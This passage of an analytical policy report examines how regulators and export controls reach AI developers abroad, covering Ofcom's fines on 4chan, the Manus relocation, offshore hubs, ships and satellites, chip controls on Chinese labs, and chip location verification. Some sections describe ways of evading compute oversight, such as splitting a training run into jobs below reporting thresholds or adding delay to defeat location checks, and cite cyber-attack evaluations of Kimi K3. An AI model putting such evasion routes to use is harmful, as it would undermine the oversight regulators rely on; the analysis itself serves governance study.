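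4chan, an American message board, ignored Ofcom's requests for information in 2025, and Ofcom fined it £20,000 plus a daily penalty. In March 2026 Ofcom added fines of £450,000 for the lack of age checks and £70,000 for two smaller breaches (Ofcom, *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*, 2026).

4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington. A federal judge, Rudolph Contreras, dismissed the case in September 2026 because Ofcom, as part of a foreign government, is immune from such suits. He found that the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*), but left open whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States.

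He also wrote that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and that they need not enforce foreign penal judgments even when the Constitution is no obstacle. Byrne (2026), who is 4chan's lawyer, reprints the passages in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. His remarks do not bind any later court. But Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October that if foreign courts get in the way, at some point "we won't be able to recover that money".

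For AI developers, the remark about penal judgments may matter more than the one about free speech. A company that sells hiring software would have trouble presenting a European fine as censorship, but it could still rely on the rule that one country's courts do not collect another's penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall stated that rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." A fine under the AI Act looks very much like a penalty, so an American developer with no European property could probably leave it unpaid as long as it stayed in the United States.

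By October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totalling more than £7 million on 11 providers. Less than 2% of that had been paid, £135,000 from two providers (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee).

The low figure reflects whom Ofcom chose to fine. Griffiths explains that most of its early cases concerned small services, the vast majority of them overseas. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) puts the fines up to June on companies based abroad, or that do not say where they are based, at £6.1 million. A large technology company usually has offices and bank accounts in Britain, so Ofcom could get a court judgment and send bailiffs. The leading American AI developers are much more like those companies than like 4chan.

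#### Blocking instead of collecting

Ofcom can also ask a British court to order payment companies and advertisers to drop a service, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) explains that no British court can shut a site down worldwide, and that these orders require a continuing breach, so Ofcom cannot have a site blocked merely for an unpaid fine. A service that breaks the law for a year and then shuts out British users can therefore leave its fine unpaid without being blocked. Griffiths has asked for the power to seek blocking orders over unpaid fines.

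Byrne says that a block would not trouble 4chan and that users could easily get round it with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. He has a point about a free message board, but an AI developer that charges its users would lose more. Its customers could disguise their location but would still have to pay, and the court can give orders to the payment company.

Byrne also says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all his clients, refused. He offers this as evidence of British overreach. But if his numbers are right, nearly all the platforms seem to have complied, left the British market or at least avoided open defiance, even though Ofcom has collected almost nothing.

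A developer can lawfully avoid these rules by leaving the market. In 2024 Meta withheld its new models that handle images from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. It avoided some legal risk but gave up European customers for those models.

### Rules that bind companies at home

American measures on developers mostly address companies with offices and staff in the United States. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, all American companies, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary, but companies may feel pressure to follow them after what happened to Anthropic in June.

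Three proposals in Congress, none of them law by early December, would go further: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to the newsletter Transformer. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

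A rule on releasing models in the United States could in principle cover Chinese developers too, much as the AI Act does in Europe. But although the US government can place an evaluator in an office in San Francisco, it would need the Chinese government's consent to place one in Hangzhou.

The lawsuit that Public Citizen and other non-profits filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 is the most drastic of these measures and has the narrowest reach. The plaintiffs ask the court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings about the technology. If the plaintiffs won, the court could enforce its order against these companies with fines and contempt proceedings, but Moonshot and DeepSeek are not defendants and could keep developing more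 advanced models.

#### Does restraint at home hand the lead to others?

Opponents of such rules argue that if only American companies slow down, foreign companies that American courts cannot command will overtake them and build equally dangerous models. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of restraint, which people on both sides tend to overlook.

Suppose, for illustration, that American developers are eight months ahead of their foreign rivals. If an approval process delays every American release by three months, their lead in released models falls to five months and stays there, because the delays do not accumulate. If a rule slows American research by 25%, American developers make nine months' progress in a year while their rivals make twelve, and the lead disappears in two years and eight months. If a court halts American development, the lead disappears in eight months.

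These calculations all assume that the followers' speed does not depend on the leader's. Defenders of regulation answer that followers learn a good deal from the leader, by studying its published work or training on its model's answers, so slowing the leader also slows the followers. They also question the value of a lead if nobody can yet control the systems that companies are racing to build. An American company that builds such a system before a Chinese one does not help the United States by being first if it loses control of the system.

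The opponents' argument seems strong against the San Francisco lawsuit and weak against outside auditors, whose work need not cause long delays. The difficult cases are in between, such as the SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities. In those cases, the argument's strength depends on how large the lead is and how much the followers rely on it.

### Moving the company: Manus

American and European developers have so far mostly argued with their regulators without moving abroad. The best-documented attempt to move an AI company out of a country's reach began in China.

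Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it laid off staff in China and rebranded itself as a Singapore company, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It had good reasons to move, because Manus relied on Anthropic's models, which Anthropic does not offer in China, and a company headquartered in Singapore does not count as Chinese under BIS's headquarters test.

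In late December Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced a review on 8 January (Caixin, *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal*, 2026). In March the authorities barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China (The Next Web, *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*, 2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued a one-line statement prohibiting the investment and telling the parties to withdraw from the deal (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026).

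When China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, the sale had closed four months earlier and was formally an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, wrote the next day that it was not clear how Meta could unwind the sale. Chinese officials could not go to California and seize the shares from Meta.

Meta gave Manus up anyway. By June, early investors, including the Chinese company Tencent, planned to buy it back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering restructuring as a joint venture incorporated in China (The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026)). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the sale. By September, it was independent again under its original founders (TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after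 Meta deal collapses* (2026)).

Nobody has explained publicly why Meta complied, but China had leverage over both sides. The founders' company had moved its registration, its headquarters and many of its jobs to Singapore. The founders were still Chinese citizens, though, and the authorities would not let them leave China. Meta's apps are blocked there, but Chinese companies that sell to foreigners spend billions of dollars a year advertising with Meta. China would have had less leverage over a company whose founders had emigrated for good and built the product abroad.

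### Borrowing another country's law

A developer could also put its computers in a country that agrees not to apply its own law to them. Estonia made such an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 for a data centre there that holds copies of Estonian government records. Luxembourg treats the site somewhat like an embassy, and Luxembourg officials may not enter without Estonia's permission.

Saudi Arabia proposed to offer this commercially. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published for comment in April 2025, describes three kinds of hub. A foreign government could run a private hub for its own use under an agreement with the kingdom. In an extended hub, a company would run the site under the foreign government's law. In a virtual hub, a Saudi provider would serve ordinary customers. Their data would come under the law of a designated foreign state, and Saudi authorities would help carry out that state's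 court orders.

A developer could use such a hub to choose between legal systems, but not to escape them all. In a hub under American law, it would be subject to American law. Every kind of hub also depends on some government's approval, and Saudi Arabia would still control the roads and electricity.

It would not control the supply of chips, either. Exporting American AI chips to Saudi Arabia requires a US licence, whichever law governs the data they process. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with conditions on security and reporting. An American developer that moved to Riyadh to avoid regulation by Congress would therefore still need the Commerce Department's permission to get American chips.

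### Ships

On the high seas, a ship is generally under the exclusive jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. Many owners choose a flag from a country with undemanding laws. A ship without a flag is worse off, because any country's warships may board a stateless vessel.

Britain faced a similar evasion in the 1960s, when Radio Caroline and other unlicensed stations broadcast pop music to British listeners from ships outside its territorial waters. In August 1967 the government made it a crime for British people to work on the ships, supply them or buy advertising on them. It did not board the ships, but most of the stations closed. Radio Caroline carried on with supplies from the Netherlands until March 1968, when the company that serviced its two ships towed them away over unpaid bills.

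A data centre would need far more from the shore than a radio station. Take 100,000 H100s, a large cluster in 2024. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they draw 140 megawatts, roughly twice the generating capacity of the largest cruise ships. Marine engines burn about 200 grams of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so the ship would need about 670 tonnes a day:

140,000 kW × 24 hours × 0.2 kg ≈ 670,000 kg

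Somebody has to sell and deliver that fuel, and a government could forbid its own companies from doing so. A floating data centre could avoid this by taking power from land, but then it would have to be close to a coast, and probably in the waters of the state its developer wanted to escape. The chips would also remain subject to the EAR at sea.

### Satellites

Customs officers and bailiffs cannot reach a satellite, and sunlight can power it. Starcloud, an American start-up, put an H100 chip into orbit in November 2025. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need about 400,000 square metres of solar panels at 25% efficiency, much more than anyone has yet built in space.

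The law is stricter in orbit than at sea. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers an object "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over it. Article VI makes states responsible for their private companies' activities in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities. An owner also cannot register a satellite in whichever state is most convenient, because the registering state must be one that launched it, paid for or arranged the launch, or supplied the territory or facility for the launch.

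American export law has a gap here, though, because the EAR do not treat launching a payload into space as an export. The November 2026 rule on remote access may therefore not cover an American company that launches its own chips from Florida and rents them to a customer in Beijing, just as it appears not to cover the data centre in Virginia. If Congress or BIS decided to close the gap, they could easily apply American law to the company.

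The operator of an orbital data centre also needs rockets, radio frequencies, ground stations and customers who pay through banks. SpaceX, which has the most rockets, asked the US Federal Communications Commission in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. The satellites would orbit hundreds of kilometres above any country's territory, but the company has its factories, launch sites and government contracts in the United States.

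## Have the controls held back developers they cannot command?

The United States cannot give orders to Moonshot or DeepSeek, so it tries to hold them back by keeping chips from them. This can leave a developer with less computing power today. It may also slow the developer's progress, but engineers can sometimes get the same result from fewer chips. It also gives the developer and its government a stronger reason to make their own chips. People who disagree about whether the controls work are often talking about different effects.

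### Who has the computing power

About 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the American research group Epoch AI. The group calculated these shares in October 2026 from customs records and an estimate of China's own chip production.

China's share is smaller when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies holds. Epoch AI estimated chipmakers' sales from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, then assigned the chips to buyers. The count leaves out smuggled chips, which may have made up a third of China's total by then.

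Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data but measures by electricity, which puts China's share at about 11%. This makes China look stronger, because less efficient chips use more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that the computing equipment at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, draws about 170 megawatts and does the work of 81,000 H100s. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, while an actual H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts with cooling included. The site has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

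Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. A 5% share is about 900,000, not counting the machines that Chinese firms rent abroad.

Lower revenue may also help explain the gap. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they might have bought far fewer chips even without export controls. But Moonshot has turned away paying customers, which a company short of money does not usually do.

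### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its output is a reasonable guide to how far China can replace foreign chips. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026. The estimate starts from the supply of memory because memory limits production. A large AI chip normally needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. Chinese companies have only begun to make HBM in quantity.

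| Ascend model | Estimated output in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI then multiplied the number of each type by its computing power relative to an H100. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, and the 5.9 million that Nvidia should sell come to 23 million:

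880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

The uncertainty in these figures is considerable, but even at the favourable extreme Huawei reaches only 6%.

Controls on manufacturing equipment explain part of this. SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Huawei compensates by wiring far more chips together in one system, which uses more electricity and makes the software harder to write.

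The memory controls have worked more slowly. Before American restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply would raise that share to about 11%. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

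These percentages can be misleading, because Nvidia supplies the whole world and China does not have to match it to train a good model. In principle, 880,000 H100-equivalents could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run, which took 2.8 million chip-hours, in a little over three hours. But many companies share the chips, newer models take much more training, and half of Huawei's output is the 950PR, which it designed for reading users' prompts rather than for training.

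Software has been a further obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers have since done better. *没有英伟达，大模型也能跑？* ("Can large models run without Nvidia?", 2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Zhipu serves one of its models entirely on Chinese chips and has a cluster of 100,000 of them for answering users. The delivery company Meituan has trained a model, LongCat-2.0, on Chinese hardware. Its claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips was so surprising that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* investigated whether it was technically plausible.

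According to the same Chinese article, in the later stages of training very large models, developers get 30–35% of the chip's theoretical speed from Huawei's 910C and 40–50% from an H100. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer that switches to a Huawei cluster with the same nominal power gets a bit over a quarter less work from it.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The US government's testing body for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI (2026) put that model about eight months behind the best American ones. It gave 35 models questions from 16 benchmarks and treated them like students sitting an exam, assigning each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, so that

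probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>δ − θ</sup>)

It then chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, and converted each ability into a score, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The lag in months is the distance between the American and Chinese trend lines. DeepSeek V4 performed much like GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

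DeepSeek thinks the gap is smaller. In its own paper, it estimates that it trails the best models by three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a set of olympiad-style maths problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer cannot train for a test it has never seen, so results on unpublished tests are probably the better guide. CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, which might make a sceptic wary, but it committed to its tests before it had the results.

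Other estimates fall in the same range. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI (2026) assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, and found its overall ability similar to that of an American model from December 2025 and its hacking ability similar to that of one from February 2026.

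The gap between Chinese and American models seemed to be closing during the summer. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models' performance shortfall had fallen to 6% in June, from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, only the two newest American models scored higher on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that the old lag of six to eight months no longer held, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By October, the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

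In early December the same firm's index gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47, which is 28% lower. But Artificial Analysis had revised its index in late October, adding harder engineering and research tasks and more private tests, and under the old version the same Kimi model came fourth. 祁 (2026), the Chinese entrepreneur who reports this in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, thinks the new tests exposed a gap that the old ones hid. That seems likely, since easier tests separate strong models from weak ones less clearly. Because the size of the gap depends on the difficulty of the tests, neither the fall to 3% nor the jump to 28% can be reliably converted into months gained or lost.

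### The test of Kimi K3

Hacking ability matters more here than an average score because BIS cites cyberattacks among its reasons for controlling chips. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute had already found that the gap between open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks shrank during 2026. In July the institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) is based on two tests.

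ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser and asks it to turn each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. The most capable American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

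For the other test, the institutes used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven of ten.

An average understates what a patient attacker could do. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 65% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). However, one success in ten is a rough basis for that calculation, and the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had a deliberate way in, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

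The institutes ran the closed American models with their safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do, but the public gets versions with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and Moonshot was about to publish weights it could never recall. The weaker Chinese model may therefore be more useful to a criminal with an ordinary account. Keeping a Chinese developer several months behind delays the arrival of a dangerous ability but gives little protection after that.

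Moonshot also may well have used restricted American chips to build Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and that Moonshot did not respond. Fable 5 had been open to the public for less than three weeks in total before Kimi K3 came out, so it could have contributed only to a late stage of training. If Kratsios is right about the chips, Kimi K3 is evidence of a leak in the controls, and offers little evidence of what a developer can do without Nvidia.

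### Running short

Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers days after releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked the chips to serve them (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Chinese technology leaders had been tempering expectations since January, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). In October, buyers of Moonshot's monthly plans complained that a few complex tasks used up their allowance. One developer calculated that the old plan had been worth almost twice as much as the new one.

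Some of this shortage comes from rising demand. Chinese users' daily token consumption grew almost fourfold in the six months to June 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *KIMI之殇* (2026), and no supplier could easily have kept up. The same article describes research and customers competing for one stock of chips. A developer in that position has to choose between earning revenue now and developing its next model.

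Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects this gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If each release still brought the same advance, a twelve-month gap would halve Moonshot's rate of progress, and its lag would grow by six months every year. The forecast comes from unnamed people and assumes a complete cut-off, which the November rule does not impose.

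*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a milder warning of a lag of up to nine months, which would be only slightly longer than the average since 2023.

Early signs suggest that the rule is affecting the rental market. Data centres in Asia have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 some weeks later. The drop could have other causes, but one would expect prices to fall if large customers were leaving.

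In July, Moonshot was still seeking more Nvidia chips for Kimi K4, a much larger model (Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*).

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

The controls have not had a clean test, because there has been no period in which Washington changed one rule and left everything else alone. It changed its rules every year from 2022 to 2026, adding memory to the controls in 2024 and, in 2025, stopping and then reconsidering sales of weaker chips. A large model takes months to plan and train, so any given Chinese model may reflect several sets of rules.

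Stockpiles also make it harder to tell when the controls took effect. The Ascend chips that Huawei made in 2025 contained much foreign material stockpiled before the memory controls of December 2024, so a researcher who compared output before and after that date would wrongly conclude that the controls had done nothing. Smuggled and rented chips cause the same problem, because they let a developer keep working as if the rule did not exist.

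Developers have also learned to do more with each chip. In November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says the model's design lets it match models three or four times its size. Some of this progress would have happened anyway, but some is probably a response to the shortage of chips.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is the biggest obstacle to judging the controls' effect. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' answers to train Chinese ones, partly to make up for a lack of chips (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). A developer that learns from the leader's answers will tend to stay a fairly steady distance behind, whether or not it has enough chips. An average lag of seven months could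 therefore occur whether the controls work well or hardly matter.

In November, Washington restricted chip rentals just as American developers were getting better at blocking distillation. The Information reported that the combination leaves Chinese companies facing a "dire future" (*Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*). Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is already late. One person familiar with the model attributes the delay partly to the blocking of distillation and says the chip rule could push the release into 2027. If Chinese models fall behind next year, the cause could be the chip rule, the blocking of distillation, or faster progress by the leading developers, which use their own models to help with research.

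### Do the controls backfire?

The controls can hold developers back even if some chips get through, because smuggling is expensive and a developer that gets half the chips it wants must run fewer experiments or serve fewer people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China the chips would be much worse. Three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects tighter controls on chips, rentals and distillation to widen the American lead considerably within three to five years. He is well placed to know what computing power is worth to a developer, but his company competes with Chinese developers.

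Critics, notably chipmakers, reply that the United States is giving up a market and creating a competitor. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia sold no H20s, the weaker chip it had designed for China, to customers there. Its H20 sales fell by $4 billion, money that could have paid for research. The loss of influence may last longer, because engineers are reluctant to leave Nvidia's chips once they write software for them. Those who cannot get the chips write for Huawei's instead, and help Huawei find and fix faults. Epoch AI doubts that Huawei will catch up this decade, but accepts that this help could lead to a cycle in which better chips and better models support each other. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that the centre of AI development could eventually move from the United States to China.

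The loss of revenue is the weaker half of this argument. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia's data-centre computing revenue was still $33.8 billion in that quarter, 50% more than a year earlier. A company that can sell nearly everything it makes elsewhere is not short of money for research. The same article reports a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chip firms have largely overcome the American curbs, but Huawei sells an alternative to American chips, so the executive has an interest in saying so.

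The argument about substitution is better. If it is right, Chinese chips should take over a growing share of the work, starting with the easiest, and Chinese production should grow quickly. Both have begun, with Zhipu serving customers on Chinese hardware and Huawei's output expected to nearly double in 2026. The argument also implies that Chinese developers would choose Chinese chips to train their best models and that Huawei would start catching up with Nvidia, but neither has happened. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and Moonshot's behaviour fits that prediction.

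If the controls are holding Chinese developers back, as supporters claim, those developers should be rationing customers' access, postponing models and taking legal risks to get Nvidia's chips. There is good evidence of rationing and some evidence of the other two. Supporters should also expect China's lag to grow, but until the autumn it did not. It stayed at around seven months through four years of controls and may have shrunk over the summer of 2026. Supporters can answer that China might have caught up without the controls, which is possible but nearly impossible to test.

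On present evidence, the controls have clearly left Chinese developers with less computing power. They have probably also slowed those developers down, though nobody can say with confidence by how much. The controls have also sped up the move to Chinese chips, more for serving models than for training them.

These effects also come at different times. A shortage hurts immediately, while a chip industry takes many years to build, so the controls could help the United States in 2027 and hurt it in 2035. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a lead in the next few years matters. Supporters and critics disagree about that at least as much as they do about chips.

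Critics of the controls usually want Washington to sell China more chips so that it stays dependent. That might have worked before 2022. Experts told AFP that the latest curbs add to Beijing's incentive to develop its own chips (*US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Relaxing the curbs would not remove that incentive. Chinese officials have seen Washington allow a chip, forbid it and allow it again, and they would be unwise to stop funding a domestic industry because Washington has most recently allowed sales. Chinese developers might still choose Nvidia's chips over Huawei's, and Huawei would then lose some of the customers it learns from. But the United States would be giving China much more computing power immediately in exchange for a smaller and less certain delay in its chipmaking.

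## What could extend controls to actors outside the law?

The United States can limit Moonshot's supply of chips, but it cannot search the company's offices or collect a fine from it. Proposals to extend controls to such developers rely on something closer to them, such as the companies that run their data centres, the chips themselves, other supplier governments or the Chinese state.

### Orders to data-centre operators

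A data-centre operator can monitor its customers' use of chips and cut them off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates both controls as ready to use now. If the operator is American, the United States could order it to use them anywhere in the world, based on its nationality. Such an order would cover chips that the operator installed years ago and does not need to replace. A threat to withhold future supplies works poorly for those chips.

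Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how much computing this would cover. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", then checked the news reports, government announcements and industry sources by hand. They identified 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, representing $360 billion of investment.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
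|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Company from the host country, other than China | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | About 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

More than half of the projects have no identified operator, partly because some are only plans. If American companies turned out to run all the projects without an identified operator, the American share of investment would rise to 84%.

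Investment is also a weak proxy for computing power. A dollar buys more where labour is cheap or the buyer gets a bulk discount, and a dollar spent on a building for storing email counts the same as one spent on H100s. Many projects disclose no value, which may be why the "other foreign" companies run 12% of projects but account for almost no recorded investment. Some planned money may never arrive. In Malaysia, 30% of projects had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction.

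Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is inside the United States:

54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76%

On this estimate, the United States has some claim over about three-quarters of the world's computing power, but only 22 percentage points of that come through operators. Epoch AI puts 72% of recently added AI computing power in the United States and 10% in China. If American companies run about half of the remaining 18%, orders to operators would add only about nine points.

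Host governments could oppose such orders. Malaysia, for example, could forbid an American operator to hand over its customers' records, which would put the operator in the same kind of conflict that Sensor faced in 1982. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate. Customers could also move to an operator from another country, and each new American order would give them more reason to leave.

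A customer that stays can hide a large job by splitting it into smaller ones. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could present the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, as 58 separate jobs, each below a reporting threshold. Operators that do not share records might never notice the split. Software can recognise AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

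The proposal has no effect in the running example, because the operator is Singaporean. It also does not cover Chinese operators or developers that own their machines.

### Chips that report where they are

A location check depends on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the landmark times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light, and they have to go both ways:

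greatest possible distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a chip that is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even over a private line that carried signals at the full speed of light, it would take 17 milliseconds.

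If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection. A fast reply therefore shows that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply is weak evidence of where it is, because anyone can add delay.

Locating a chip by signal timing depends heavily on having landmarks close by. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, first timed signals between a rented machine in Sofia and 30 distant servers. This narrowed the machine's location only to a circle more than 3,000 kilometres in radius and could not rule out Reykjavik. With 168 public measuring devices, they placed an Nvidia B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed site and ruled out all eleven false locations they tried. The nearest device got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 79 kilometres of that device.

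That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in Singapore or Johor, just across the strait. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the method as relatively imprecise. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls and are too easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

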